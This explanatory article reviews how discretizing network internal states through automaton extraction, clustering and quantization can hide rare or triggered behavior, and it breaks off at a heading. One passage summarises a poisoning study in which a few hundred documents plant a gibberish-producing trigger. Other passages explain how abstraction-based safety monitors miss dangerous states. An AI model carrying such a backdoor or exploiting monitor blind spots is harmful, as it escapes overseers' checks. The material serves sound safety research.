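# Does discretizing a neural network's internal states hide the behaviors that matter for safety?

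## What does it mean to discretize a network's internal states?

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a recording, into an output by computing long lists of numbers. The list at a given layer, or at a given step in a sequence, is called an internal state, or activation. Discretizing these states means sorting them into a finite number of groups and treating all the states in a group as the same. Researchers have done this since at least the 1990s, first with small networks that recognized strings of symbols and more recently with large language models. A few dozen groups are much easier to draw, search or check than a space with thousands of continuous dimensions. But discretizing discards the differences between states in the same group, and a dangerous behavior may depend on those differences.

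### Internal states, cells and transitions

The simplest case is a recurrent network, which processes a sequence one item at a time and carries a single list of numbers, its state, from each step to the next. *DeepCruiser* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2018), which presents a testing tool for speech recognition, describes each step as a function that takes the current state and the next input item and returns a new state and an output. The state starts as a list of zeros and holds whatever the network retains of the earlier input. The sequence of steps that one input causes is called a trace.

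In transformers, the architecture behind current language models, the internal state is spread across many vectors. Gaperon-8B, an open model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026), has 32 layers and holds 4,096 numbers at each layer for every token (a word or fragment of a word). Besides the numbers for the latest token, such a model carries forward a key-value cache, a store of vectors computed from all the earlier tokens at every layer. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) shows that this cache is an exact internal state in the engineer's sense, since the next cache depends only on the present one and the incoming token. *Bottlenecked Transformers* (2025) likewise treats the cache as the model's memory and the final-layer vector as a summary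 of the current step. A method that discretizes one vector at one layer therefore uses only part of the state. The model can have the same vector at two different moments and still produce different text afterward, because the caches differ.

A discretization is a rule that assigns every internal state to one of finitely many cells and treats all states in the same cell as the same. Du and colleagues build theirs as a grid. They use principal component analysis to find the directions along which the recorded states vary most, keep the first *k* directions, and cut each into *m* equal intervals. This gives *m*^*k* cells, so three directions with ten intervals each give 1,000. Other methods set the boundaries based on the data. *DeepSeer* (2023), for example, fits a Gaussian mixture, a set of overlapping bell-shaped distributions, and assigns one cell to each.

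Du and colleagues link two cells with an abstract transition if at least one state in the first cell moves to a state in the second. The cells and transitions together form an abstract model, which an analyst can study in place of the network. The model's fidelity is how well it matches the network. One simple measure is the agreement rate, the share of sampled inputs on which the two give the same output. Du and colleagues take their transitions from traces recorded on training data, so the abstract model may lack moves that the network could make but did not make during recording.

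Merging states can also make transitions ambiguous, because two states in the same cell may go to different cells on the same input symbol. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020) describes this conflict as usual when people extract machines by clustering. The builder can keep both transitions, attach probabilities to them, or keep only the more frequent one, which removes rare transitions by design.

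### How coarse may the cells be?

Strictly speaking, a network's internal states are already discrete on a digital computer, because the computer stores each number in a fixed number of bits, commonly 16. At 16 bits each, a state of 4,096 numbers takes 65,536 bits and has 2^65,536 possible bit patterns, a figure with almost 20,000 digits. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) states the general rule that a recurrent network with *D* numbers of *k* bits each is equivalent to a finite automaton with 2^(*kD*) states. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed list of states and transitions.

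They also prove that every fixed-precision transformer, in the idealized form they study, has an equivalent finite automaton. For some transformers, the smallest such automaton is doubly exponential in the size of the transformer. Under standard assumptions, even deciding whether a transformer of this kind accepts any input takes at least doubly exponential time. So finiteness alone is of little practical use, because nobody can list the states and almost none of them will ever occur.

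Methods vary enormously in how many of these patterns they group into one cell. Storing each of the 4,096 numbers in 8 bits still leaves 2^32,768 patterns. By contrast, LUNA, an earlier framework for analyzing language models, needed between hundreds and millions of abstract states, according to *ReGA* (Wei, Wu and Sun, 2025). *Inducing Regular Grammars Using Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017) increases the number of clusters until the extracted machine matches the network's classifications more than 99% of the time. This rule favors coarse cells and counts every disagreement equally.

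### Four purposes

People discretize for different reasons, and each reason makes a different kind of error costly.

An abstract model meant to explain a network has to be small enough to read. *DeepSeer* turns the hidden states of a recurrent network into a state diagram that users explore to understand and debug the network. Users may still learn a good deal from a diagram that lacks a rare transition.

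Verification leaves less room for error because it aims to prove a statement about every input in some range. *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks Through Rule Extraction* (2018) clusters the hidden states, counts the transitions between clusters, and keeps only the more frequent transitions. The resulting automaton is compact and easy to check, but a proof about it applies to the network only if the discarded transitions don't affect the property being proved.

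In monitoring, the network keeps running and the abstract model runs beside it as a detector, which raises no alarm if it misses a harmful state. Wei and colleagues record a language model's middle-layer states on safe and harmful examples, reduce them to between 8 and 64 directions that separate the two, and cluster the reduced states into abstract states. They then give the abstract states and the transitions between them safety scores and set a threshold. The detector scored 0.975 on prompts and 0.985 on whole conversations, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

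The last purpose is to run the network more efficiently. Quantization stores numbers in fewer bits, so nearby values become equal. *RTP-LLM* (2026), on Alibaba's system for serving language models, describes cutting weights and intermediate states from 16 bits to 8 or 4. Unlike a separate abstract model built for analysis, the quantized network is the one that answers users, so any error quantization introduces changes the network's real behavior.

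Quantization also covers two easily confused operations, rounding weights and rounding activations. Training fixes the weights, which are then the same for every input, while the network computes new activations for each input. Rounding the weights changes the function the network computes but does not merge internal states, because the activations can stay at 16 bits. Rounding the activations merges states that fall within the same very small grid cell. *Quantize What Counts* (2025) separates three settings: weights only, weights together with activations, and the key-value cache. Evidence that 4-bit weights are harmless is not direct evidence about coarse cells in activation space, or vice versa.

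### A one-dimensional example

A toy network shows how much cell labels matter. Suppose the internal state is a single number *h*, spread evenly between 0 and 1 over ordinary inputs. The output is dangerous only when *h* lies between 0.730 and 0.731. The discretization divides the range into two cells at 0.5.

Majority labelling gives each cell the output that most of its states produce. The lower cell contains no dangerous states, and only one in 500 states in the upper cell is dangerous, so both cells get the label "safe". The abstract model therefore never produces a dangerous output, but it agrees with the network on 99.9% of inputs and would pass the 99% rule above.

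An even older method does no better. According to *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (2017), Omlin and Giles used a single sample from each cell to determine the cell's classification and transitions. If that sample were chosen at random, the upper cell would be classified as "safe" 499 times in 500.

Cautious labelling marks a cell "possibly dangerous" if any state in it is dangerous. The same idea is standard in software verification. *Craig Interpolation in Program Verification* (Rümmer, 2026) describes it as existential abstraction, in which a cell counts as an error state if it contains one, and has a transition if any of its states does. The result is an over-approximation, a model with every behavior of the original and possibly others. *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (2013) calls this a "may"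 abstraction and contrasts it with a "must" abstraction, which keeps only guaranteed behavior and can therefore miss some. In the toy network, cautious labelling misses no dangerous states, but it flags half of all visits, and 499 of every 500 flags are false alarms.

The usual way to reduce false alarms is refinement, which splits cells to make the abstract model more precise. With equal cells, and ignoring the endpoints of the dangerous interval, the toy network behaves as follows.

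| Number of cells | Dangerous visits that majority labelling catches | Visits that cautious labelling flags | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | none | 50% | 0.2% |
| 10 | none | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | none | 1% | 10% |
| 1,000 | all | 0.1% | 100% |

Cautious labelling improves with every split, while majority labelling misses every dangerous state until such states fill most of a cell. Refinement is easy in one dimension, but splitting the range of each of 4,096 numbers in half just once would produce 2^4,096 cells. Many methods therefore first reduce the state to a few directions. If the dangerous difference lies along a discarded direction, no amount of splitting will recover it.

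Cautious labelling also requires knowing whether *any* state in the cell is dangerous, which takes a proof about the whole cell rather than a sample from it. Among 1,000 random states of the toy network, there is a 37% chance that none falls in the dangerous interval. In that case, cautious labelling from the sample produces the same all-safe model as the majority method. The grid of Du and colleagues has this limit, since they describe it as over-approximating the traces they observed, which is weaker than over-approximating the network.

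### Rare, off-distribution and adversarially triggered behavior

The two-cell model with majority labels fails in the same narrow interval whatever the inputs are, but how often it fails and what would reveal the failure depend on where the inputs come from.

Rare behavior occurs on ordinary inputs, but seldom. In the toy network, it is the one visit in a thousand that lands in the interval. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) study two real examples, responses that run on far too long and responses that collapse into repetition. Both are rare on ordinary prompts and do not show up in average-case tests. Tests can miss rare behavior because they are small relative to deployment. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out that test sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of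 queries, while deployed models process billions a day. More tests of the same kind would eventually reveal the behavior.

Off-distribution inputs are unlike those used to build or test the abstract model. Suppose unfamiliar inputs push *h* into the range from 0.7 to 0.8. Danger is now ten times as frequent and agreement falls to 99%, and no number of tests on the old inputs would have revealed this. This can happen without anyone intending harm. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a fixed-precision transformer cannot do arithmetic correctly on inputs of unlimited length. It must make a mistake when adding a long enough row of ones, partly because its codes for position start to repeat and very small attention weights round to zero. Tests on short sums would not show this. Long conversations raise a similar problem for safety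 testing. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) found that safe answers on the first turn do not guarantee safe answers later, though the users there kept pressing a harmful request, so the case is partly adversarial.

Adversarially triggered behavior appears only on inputs someone has chosen or planted to produce it. An attacker who can steer *h* to 0.7305 gets the dangerous output every time, and the abstract model agrees with the network on none of those inputs. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted such a trigger in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. As few as 250 poisoned documents were enough, which was 0.00016% of the training text for the largest model. The models wrote normally until the trigger phrase appeared and then produced gibberish.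 Ordinary test inputs do not contain the phrase, so testing more of them does not reveal the behavior. Once the model is in use, the attacker decides how often the behavior occurs.

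## When do a network's internal states behave like discrete states?

Putting two internal states in the same cell loses nothing if the network would behave identically from either of them. In automata theory, two states are equivalent if and only if they give the same outputs for all possible future inputs. Kolen used this definition in *Fool's Gold* (1993) to criticize early work that extracted finite automata from recurrent networks by clustering. Clustering groups nearby states, which can give different outputs for the same future inputs.

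Under this definition, two states differ if the network behaves differently from them on even one continuation, including one that no ordinary user would type. A tester can prove that two states differ by finding such a continuation. If the tester finds none, the states may still differ, no matter how many continuations were tried, unless the tester already knows a limit on how many distinct states the network has.

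### Nearby states with different futures

Kolen showed that nearly identical states can later produce different outputs, using a recurrent network of three units that receives no input. Each unit applies tanh, a function that maps any number to one between −1 and 1. The network outputs A when the first unit is below zero and B otherwise. Kolen ran it from 1,000 starting points inside a ball of radius 0.01. All the runs gave the same output for six steps. At step seven, the first unit was below zero in only some of the runs, so some gave A and others B. By step fifty, the runs had spread over the whole attractor, the set of states the network visits in the long run.

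Smaller cells would only delay the split, because the distances between the points grow exponentially until the points cover the attractor. An abstract model of this network will therefore have ambiguous transitions no matter how small its cells are, even though the network is deterministic.

Kolen's other example shows that the choice of cells can change how complex a system appears. A point moves around a circle at constant speed, and an observer records its position at regular intervals. If the observer divides the circle into a right and a left half, each lap gives a run of r's followed by a run of l's, and the two runs differ in length by at most one. The records of many points with different speeds form a language of strings such as rrrlll and rrrrlll. No finite automaton can recognize this language, because it would have to count the r's without limit. A machine with a stack for memory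 can, so the language is context-free. If the observer divides the circle into three regions instead, the same motion produces strings such as rrrcclll, in which three counts must match to within one. That language is context-sensitive, a more complex class.

The example depends on the pooling, because a single point at a fixed speed produces at most three different strings with two regions and at most seven with three regions, and a finite automaton can recognize any finite set of strings. Still, the choice of regions clearly affects how complex a system appears to be.

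Kolen's three-unit network had no task, but trained networks can also have states that a small set of cells can't describe. *Representation Beyond Finite States*, by Wiles, Blair and Bodén, reviews networks with two hidden units that learned to predict strings of a's followed by an equal number of b's. The training strings had at most 11 of each letter, yet many of the networks handled 12 and 13, and one handled 18. In a typical solution, each a moves the state closer to a fixed point, multiplying the remaining distance by about 0.775. Each b then moves the state away from a second fixed point, multiplying that distance by about 1.36. The two rates nearly cancel, so the state crosses the output boundary after the right number of b's.

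Such a network stores its count as the state's distance from the first fixed point, which shrinks with each a. If the state starts 0.5 away, it is within 0.01 after 16 a's, so if the cell around the fixed point has a radius of 0.01, all larger counts fall in the same cell.

Kolen conceded that a network's real dynamics may not matter to an engineer who trains the network only to find a good automaton and then discards the network. The dynamics do matter in monitoring, because the network keeps running.

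### How fast rounding errors grow

A simple bound shows when discretization errors die out and when they build up. Suppose one step of the network, on any given input, stretches the distance between two states by a factor of at most *L*. Suppose also that the abstract model replaces each state with a representative of its cell that lies at most *r* away. Let *e*_*t* be the distance between the network's state and the abstract model's state after *t* steps, with both starting from the same point. Each step stretches the existing error by at most *L*, and rounding adds at most *r*:

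*e*_(*t*+1) ≤ *L* · *e*_*t* + *r*

Starting from zero, the error is at most *r* after one step, *r*(1 + *L*) after two, and in general

*e*_*t* ≤ *r*(1 + *L* + … + *L*^(*t*−1)).

When *L* is below 1, the sum in brackets never reaches 1/(1 − *L*). With *r* = 0.01, the bound behaves as follows.

| Stretching factor *L* | Largest possible error after 10 steps | In the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.045 | stays under 0.05 |
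| 1 | 0.10 | grows by 0.01 per step |
| 1.5 | 1.13 | grows exponentially |

An error of 1.13 is more than half the range of a tanh unit. These are worst cases, and the actual error may be much smaller. But even a small error can change the output. With *L* = 0.8, the abstract model is guaranteed to give the right output only when the network's state is at least 0.05 from the nearest output boundary. In the one-dimensional toy network described earlier, the dangerous interval was 0.001 wide, so no state inside it meets this condition. Limiting the error to half that width would take *r* = 0.0001, which is 100 times finer.

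The bound *L* must also hold for every state and input, because an attacker can search for the inputs that stretch distances most. Approximate bisimulation, a method for proving that two systems stay within a set tolerance of each other, depends on such a bound.

The borderline case, *L* = 1, matters for several recurrent designs for long sequences, including Mamba and Gated DeltaNet. These models are affine, meaning that for a given input, the next state is a fixed matrix times the present state plus a fixed vector. Chung, Choi and Kim (2026) proved in *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics* that such models can't correct errors that move the state toward a wrong answer. Some input sequences, such as two swaps that cancel, should leave every discrete state where it was. If the model returns each reference state exactly to its place after such a sequence,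 it also preserves the difference between any two reference states. Because the map is affine, it preserves any error along those directions too. These errors therefore never shrink, and new errors add to them.

Chung and colleagues trained small models on sequences of up to 60 items and tested them on up to 1,000. The tasks were parity (whether a count is odd or even), counting modulo six, and tracking the order of three objects through a series of rearrangements. A tanh network and a network with state-dependent gates kept at least 90% accuracy at length 1,000 on all three. Mamba did not keep that accuracy beyond length 60 on any of them. Gated DeltaNet kept it to 1,000 on parity, but at best to 100 on counting modulo six and 200 on the rearrangements. The theorem does not rule out success on long sequences, and one affine model, a token-gated network, reached 1,000 on the rearrangements.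 But an automaton that matches an affine model for 60 steps may no longer match it at step 500.

### Robust computation and noise

The best theoretical support for discrete states is a theorem in Casey (1996), *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation*, about recurrent networks that simulate a finite automaton despite small disturbances. According to *DTRNN based on sigmoid units*, an online text on recurrent networks, the theorem shows that such a network must have a separate region of state space for each state of the automaton. Each region is a closed set with nonzero volume.

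The same text lists conditions for a network to behave as a finite-state machine. A given input symbol must take every point in a region into the one region that the automaton prescribes, and every point must give the prescribed output. A network that meets these conditions also meets Kolen's definition, and using the regions as cells loses nothing. But the theorem applies only if the network computes robustly, which someone has to establish for each trained network. Parts of the state space may also lie outside every region, and an unusual input could push the network there.

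Casey also concluded that recurrent networks with noise in their states can perform only finite-state computations. Maass and Orponen, in *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations*, found that the proof wrongly assumed that a closed, bounded set can contain only finitely many separate regions with interiors. Infinitely many separate intervals fit between 0 and 1, such as those from 1/3 to 1/2, from 1/5 to 1/4, from 1/7 to 1/6 and so on. Casey (1998), in *Correction to Proof That Recurrent Neural Networks Can Robustly Recognize Only Regular Languages*, supplied a correct proof of the same conclusion.

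Maass and Orponen proved more generally that, under mild conditions, arbitrarily small noise restricts a network to regular languages, the ones that finite automata can recognize. Their theorem covers networks whose answers are only probably correct. They also showed that for every regular language, some network recognizes it perfectly as long as the noise never moves the state by more than a small fixed amount. Rounding states to nearby cell representatives is a similar bounded disturbance, so a suitably built network can tolerate it.

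The general theorem is of limited use for safety because its automaton reproduces only the answer that the noisy network gives more often than not. A network that is right 90% of the time and one that is always right can correspond to the same automaton, so the automaton leaves out the failures that noise causes. The automaton may also be very large, since the bound on its size depends on the dimension of the state space, among other things.

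Gaussian noise, which can occasionally move a state a long way, is much more damaging than small, bounded errors. Maass and Sontag proved in *A Precise Characterization of the Class of Languages Recognized by Neural Nets* that a recurrent network with such noise cannot reliably recognize even the strings that begin with 0. Wherever two runs start, each noisy step brings the probability distributions of their states closer together by at least a fixed factor. Information about the first symbol therefore fades, and for long strings only the last few symbols can matter. Ordinary digital hardware does not add Gaussian noise as a network runs, so the result doesn't directly predict how deployed models will behave, but it shows that tolerating small, bounded errors doesn't protect a network from rare large ones.

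Adding noise during training can also help a network form discrete states. In *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages*, Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2020) added noise to networks of 20 tanh units. The tanh curve is steep near zero and almost flat at its ends, so a unit can give a steady output despite the noise only by staying near −1 or 1. The active units did so, and the internal states formed compact clusters. For a language called Tomita 3, which restricts runs of a's and b's, the network had eight clusters. Each input symbol took all the states in one cluster to the same next cluster. After merging equivalent clusters, they obtained the smallest possible automaton for the language, which has five states.

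They trained the networks on strings of at most 100 characters and tested them on strings of a million. Accuracy stayed at 100%, while a standard LSTM, a recurrent network with gated memory, began to fail on Tomita 3 after about 300,000 characters. After random displacements, the states returned to the cluster centers within a few steps, so in terms of the error bound, these networks shrink distances near the clusters. This is good evidence of stability, though random displacements are a weaker test than displacements chosen by an attacker.

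### How training can merge states

Discrete states can also form without added noise. In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, van Rossem and Saxe (2025) followed this process in a 100-unit recurrent network that learned streaming parity, the task of reporting after each symbol whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. They trained the network on all sequences of up to ten symbols. At every stage of training, they extracted an automaton by treating the internal state after each sequence as an automaton state and merging states whose activations coincided.

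The network first learned a complete tree with a separate state for each training sequence, in effect memorizing the answers. The states then began to merge. Once the automaton became finite, errors fell suddenly at every sequence length, and the network generalized to sequences of up to 10,000 symbols. In all 103,460 pairs of states that merged, both states produced the same outputs for every possible future input, so training had grouped states as Kolen's definition requires.

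The explanation rests on continuity. Suppose two states should lead to the same outputs and one already does. Moving the other state closer to it then also improves the other's output, so training tends to pull them together. In a simplified model of two nearby states, van Rossem and Saxe find that the squared distance between them ends at

*A*/2 + √(*A*²/4 + *B*²).

*B* is zero when the two states should give the same outputs after every continuation in the training data. *A* is negative when there is enough data and the initial weights are small. If both conditions hold, the distance between the states is zero and they merge. With too little data or large initial weights, the network kept the tree and did no better than chance on sequences of 100 symbols.

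The formula also applies to rare behavior. Suppose the two states should differ after just one of *N* continuations, perhaps one that contains a planted trigger. As *N* grows with everything else fixed, *B* stays the same size while *A* becomes more negative roughly in proportion to *N*, so the final distance shrinks roughly as 1/√*N*. The model therefore predicts that training will keep the two states apart, but only slightly, and a coarse cell could easily merge them. This prediction is tentative because the model leaves out regularization, noise and interactions among more than two states.

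Even after successful training, many equivalent states never merged, so the final automaton had far more than the two states that parity needs. These redundant states are harmless, but because of them, an analyst who allows only as many cells as the task requires may put states that don't belong together in the same cell.

### Do internal states cluster by meaning?

Clusters of internal states are weak evidence on their own that a network has learned discrete states, because untrained networks have them too. Kolen showed this in *The Origin of Clusters in Recurrent Neural Network State Space* (1994) by feeding strings from the Reber grammar, a small artificial language, to networks with random weights. The internal states clustered by the most recent symbols. Each symbol applied a random transformation that usually shrank the state space, so the latest symbol determined the rough location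 of the state, the one before it determined the location within that area, and so on. The last two symbols also happen to determine the state of the Reber grammar, so the clusters looked as if the network had learned the grammar.

A better test compares the clusters with a known automaton. Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues (2023), in *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth*, did this for 1,350 networks trained on 59 regular languages. They ran the correct automaton alongside each network and recorded which automaton state matched each internal state. Then they clustered the internal states and scored each clustering's ambiguity, from 0 if the internal states in each cluster all match one automaton state to 1 if every cluster mixes all the automaton states evenly.

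The results mostly support the clustering hypothesis. When Muškardin and colleagues allowed k-means, a common clustering method, eight clusters for each state of the smallest correct automaton, it scored perfectly on 58% of the networks. The average ambiguity was 0.018. Ambiguity also fell as the networks became more accurate during training, so the clusters reflect training and not only the clustering found in random networks. But in the worst case, ambiguity was 0.67. Another method, mean shift, was almost always perfect, but it sometimes found about 1,500 clusters among 2,500 states, so it hardly grouped them.

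Logistic regression, a simple classifier, separated the automaton states perfectly in 91% of the networks, though it was trained on the correct labels, which the clustering methods did not have. In many networks, then, the states were separable but k-means put the boundaries in the wrong places. Muškardin and colleagues conclude that safety-critical applications, such as autonomous driving, cannot rely on the clustering hypothesis alone.

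The experiment's average ambiguity may overstate how well the method captures rare behavior, because it weights each cluster by the number of sampled states in it. If "safe" and "dangerous" are the two automaton states, the two-cell version of the toy network has an ambiguity of about 0.01, which is lower than the experiment's average. Yet if each cell is labeled by its majority, this version misses every dangerous state.

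Other studies give mixed evidence. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (2026) builds transducers, which are automata that turn one string into another, from the hidden states of recurrent networks. It reports that they perform well and presents this as support for the view that these networks organize their states much as finite automata do. Marzen and Crutchfield (2022), in *Probabilistic Deterministic Finite Automata and Recurrent Networks, Revisited*, tested how well networks predict sequences generated by probabilistic finite automata. Even optimized networks tended to fall about 5% short of the best possible accuracy, so a network does not necessarily match the finite-state source it predicts. *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models* (2025) describes recurrent networks that switch at random between discrete kinds of output while their internal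 states follow continuous paths, so discrete outputs do not prove that the internal states are discrete.

### How far this carries over to transformers

Kolen's definition applies to transformers unchanged if "state" means the whole key-value cache. The theorems about regions and noise are harder to transfer because they concern a state space of fixed dimension, and the cache gains new vectors with every token. The states after 100 and 1,000 tokens lie in spaces of different dimension, so a region in one has no direct counterpart in the other.

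A recurrent network overwrites its state at every step, and old errors fade if the updates shrink the distances between states. A transformer normally keeps each cache entry as first computed, so a rounding error in an early entry stays there. The error's effect depends on how strongly later tokens attend to that entry, and an unusual prompt could make them attend strongly to an entry that ordinary text leaves almost unused. The bound above follows one error from step to step. A version for transformers would have to cover every stored entry and every way of attending to it.

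There is little direct evidence on whether transformers merge states during training. Van Rossem and Saxe looked for merging in a single-layer transformer that learned modular subtraction, where numbers wrap around as on a clock, and found no clear merging in its hidden layer. The attention matrix, which records how strongly each token draws on the others, did show a pattern like the recurrent network's, in which states first multiplied and then merged. Cells based only on the hidden layer, where monitoring methods often look, would not have shown this pattern.

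## How are finite-state machines extracted from networks, and what do they miss?

Most extraction methods build a small automaton from a trained network's recorded internal states. At least initially, they assume that nearby states lead to similar later behavior, which Kolen disputed. They differ mainly in how they handle two states that were grouped into the same cell but lead to different behavior. That choice largely determines whether the automaton retains a rare behavior.

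### Clustering, step by step

*Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging* (Merrill and Tsilivis, 2022) uses a typical clustering method as a baseline. The analyst feeds strings to the network and records its internal state after every symbol, along with whether the string so far is valid. K-means then groups the recorded states into 20 clusters, which become the states of the automaton. The cluster that contains the network's starting state becomes the initial state. A cluster is accepting if most of its recorded states came from valid strings, and rejecting otherwise. For each symbol, a cluster's transition goes to the cluster that most of its members move to.

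The last step is minimization, which removes states that no input can reach and merges equivalent states. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* explains that every language a finite automaton can recognize has a unique smallest automaton. Minimization doesn't change which strings the automaton accepts, so any errors come from the earlier steps.

A small example shows how the majority vote can delete a rare transition. Suppose an analyst records 1,000 strings, each with some a's (ten on average) followed by five b's. Clustering gives three cells, and the network's output is safe in cells 1 and 2 and dangerous in cell 3. From most of cell 2, b leads back to cell 1, but from a small part of it, b leads to cell 3. The network's state lies in that small part after exactly seven a's, which occur in ten of the strings.

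| Current cell | Symbol | Next cell | Times recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | 2 | 1,000 |
| 2 | a | 2 | 9,000 |
| 2 | b | 1 | 990 |
| 2 | b | 3 | 10 |
| 1 | b | 1 | 3,960 |
| 3 | b | 3 | 40 |

The third and fourth rows conflict, and the vote keeps the third. Nothing now leads to cell 3, so minimization removes it. Cells 1 and 2 are both safe and lead only to each other or themselves, so minimization merges them. This leaves a one-state automaton that labels every string safe. It agrees with the network on 99% of the recorded strings but is wrong whenever someone types seven a's and then a b.

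Merrill and Tsilivis saw a similar collapse on Tomita 7, a language of strings with at most four alternating blocks of b's and a's. The clustering baseline matched the network on only 57% of test strings, and its smallest automaton had one state instead of the four required to recognize the language.

### Splitting cells instead of voting

In *Automated Abstraction of Dynamic Neural Systems for Natural Language Processing*, Jacobsson, Frank and Federici found a conflict of this kind in a network with 1,000 recurrent units that predicted the next word in simple English sentences. In an early five-state automaton, the word "woman" led 96% of the time to a state that predicted "that", and 4% of the time to a state that predicted the end of the sentence. A majority vote would have deleted the rare prediction, which was correct even though no training sentence had ended with a female noun.

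Jacobsson and colleagues' algorithm, CrySSMEx, splits ambiguous cells and merges equivalent ones until no conflicts remain in the recorded data. In this experiment it stopped after 38 rounds. The automata became more accurate but also very hard to read, partly because the algorithm treats a transition recorded once the same as any other. Jacobsson and colleagues suggest omitting infrequent states to make the automata easier to understand, but that would bring back the original problem.

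*Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* splits a cluster when the conflicting transitions each occur more often than a set minimum, and deletes any that fall below it. In the example above, it would delete the dangerous transition if the minimum were over ten.

A network gives some output for any string, but a transducer extracted from it gives none if the string requires a transition that was never recorded. In that paper, the researchers therefore generated extra strings to cover more of the possible inputs. Without them, accuracy fell by up to 8 percentage points on the word-inflection and pronunciation data they tested.

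The transducers worked on real language data, but their accuracy varied widely by language. It ranged from 38% for Tagalog to 99% for Chichewa on inflecting words, and from 6% for Korean to 60% for Romanian on predicting pronunciation. These figures measure how often the transducers gave the correct answer, not how often they agreed with the network. For Cebuano, the extracted transducer was as accurate as one built by hand, but it had 280 states while the hand-built one had 30.

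### State merging and probabilistic automata

Merrill and Tsilivis's method starts with too many states and merges them. They build a tree with one state for each prefix of the sampled strings, and label each state with the network's decision. They merge two states if the labels match and the internal-state vectors point in nearly the same direction (cosine similarity above 0.99). With 300 strings, the method recovered the correct automaton for six of the seven Tomita languages in every run. On Tomita 7, it averaged 99.6% accuracy and recovered the correct automaton in three of five runs.

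The result depends heavily on the similarity threshold. When Merrill and Tsilivis lowered it to 0.5 on another Tomita language, the method merged so many states that the automaton accepted only the empty string. Even a strict threshold can merge states that behave differently on one rare continuation, because the test compares only the states themselves, not what follows them. The merged state keeps both sets of transitions, and by the usual convention the automaton accepts a string if any path accepts it. In the example above, merging the states after six and seven a's therefore produces false alarms if "accept" means dangerous, and hides the danger if "accept" means safe.

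Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Interpreting Recurrent Neural Networks through Probabilistic Abstraction*, keep conflicting transitions and assign them probabilities. They replace each internal state with the label of its cluster, so each input becomes a sequence of labels, and count how many sequences start with each prefix. In their illustration, 80 of 100 sequences start with *a*. Of these, 50 continue with another *a* and 30 with *b*, so the two transitions get probabilities of 0.625 and 0.375. The algorithm then merges prefixes that end in the same cluster and have similar probabilities for what comes next.

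They tested this on 20 recurrent networks with 512 units each, ten LSTMs and ten GRUs (another gated design), trained on the Tomita languages, balanced parentheses and two sets of movie reviews. Fidelity, here the agreement rate on held-out data, ranged from 82% to over 95%. A clustering baseline that kept only the most frequent transitions reached 52% to about 65%. On the IMDB reviews, the longer of the two sets, fidelity averaged 96%, compared with 62% for the baseline.

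This is strong evidence that discarding less frequent transitions loses a lot of ordinary behavior. But the probabilistic automaton has a weakness with rare behavior, because its merging test becomes more lenient as the number of visits to a point falls. With the published formula and constant, the tolerance exceeds 1 even for a point visited 1,000 times, so no difference in probabilities could prevent a merge.

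Second, the automaton predicts from the network's own sequence of clusters, not from the input. In the example above, it would keep the move from cell 2 to cell 3 with a probability of 0.1% and label the dangerous strings correctly once the network had entered cell 3. That may be enough for a monitor that runs beside the network, but an analyst with only the automaton could not tell which strings cause the move.

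### Searching for counterexamples

In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav adapt L*, an algorithm that learns an automaton from the answers to two kinds of query. A membership query asks whether a given string belongs to the language, and running the network on the string gives the answer. An equivalence query asks whether a proposed automaton matches the network on every string. If it does not, the answer must include a counterexample, a string on which the two differ.

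Equivalence queries are the hard part, so Weiss and colleagues approximate them. They start with one cell that contains every internal state of the network. Their program explores strings in order of length and tracks the cell and the automaton state that each string reaches. If two strings reach the same cell but different automaton states, some continuation must separate those states in the automaton but not in the cells. The program adds that continuation to both strings and runs the network on the results. If the network disagrees with the automaton on either extended string, that string is a counterexample. If they agree on both, the cell is too coarse, and a classifier splits it in two.

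The method was fast and accurate on networks that had learned simple languages. It recovered the correct automaton for each of the seven Tomita languages in under two seconds. In 54 further experiments on random languages, it extracted an automaton for exactly the intended language 36 times.

The method's most useful results for safety came from networks that seemed perfect but still made errors. One GRU had correctly classified all of its roughly 44,600 training strings as having balanced or unbalanced parentheses. The search found an unbalanced string that the network wrongly accepted, while random sampling of up to 1,000 strings of each length found none.

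Another network, an LSTM trained to recognize simple email addresses, scored 100% on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. Within seconds, the search found that the network accepted "25.net", "5x.nem" and "2hs.net", none of which contains an @ sign. Random sampling found no counterexample in 400 seconds beyond the one supplied at the start. Weiss and colleagues report that such failures were common among networks with perfect training and test scores.

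The best argument for extraction as a safety tool is that it can find real errors in a network even when it doesn't produce a good automaton. For the email network, the method proposed a 134-state automaton that did little better than chance on the training strings, and then ran out of time. The failed extraction still produced errors that anyone could check by running the network.

The search can also miss behaviors because it does not continue past a cell it has already visited unless it finds a conflict. With the cells from the three-cell example, it would stop after the second a, because the network would still be in cell 2, and would never try seven a's. Weiss and colleagues partly guard against this by splitting the first cell aggressively and supplying one accepted and one rejected string at the start. An analyst who already knew a dangerous string could supply it, but someone looking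 for an unknown trigger would not have one. In one of the 54 experiments, the method settled on a two-state automaton that matched the network poorly.

### Can anyone decide whether an automaton matches a network?

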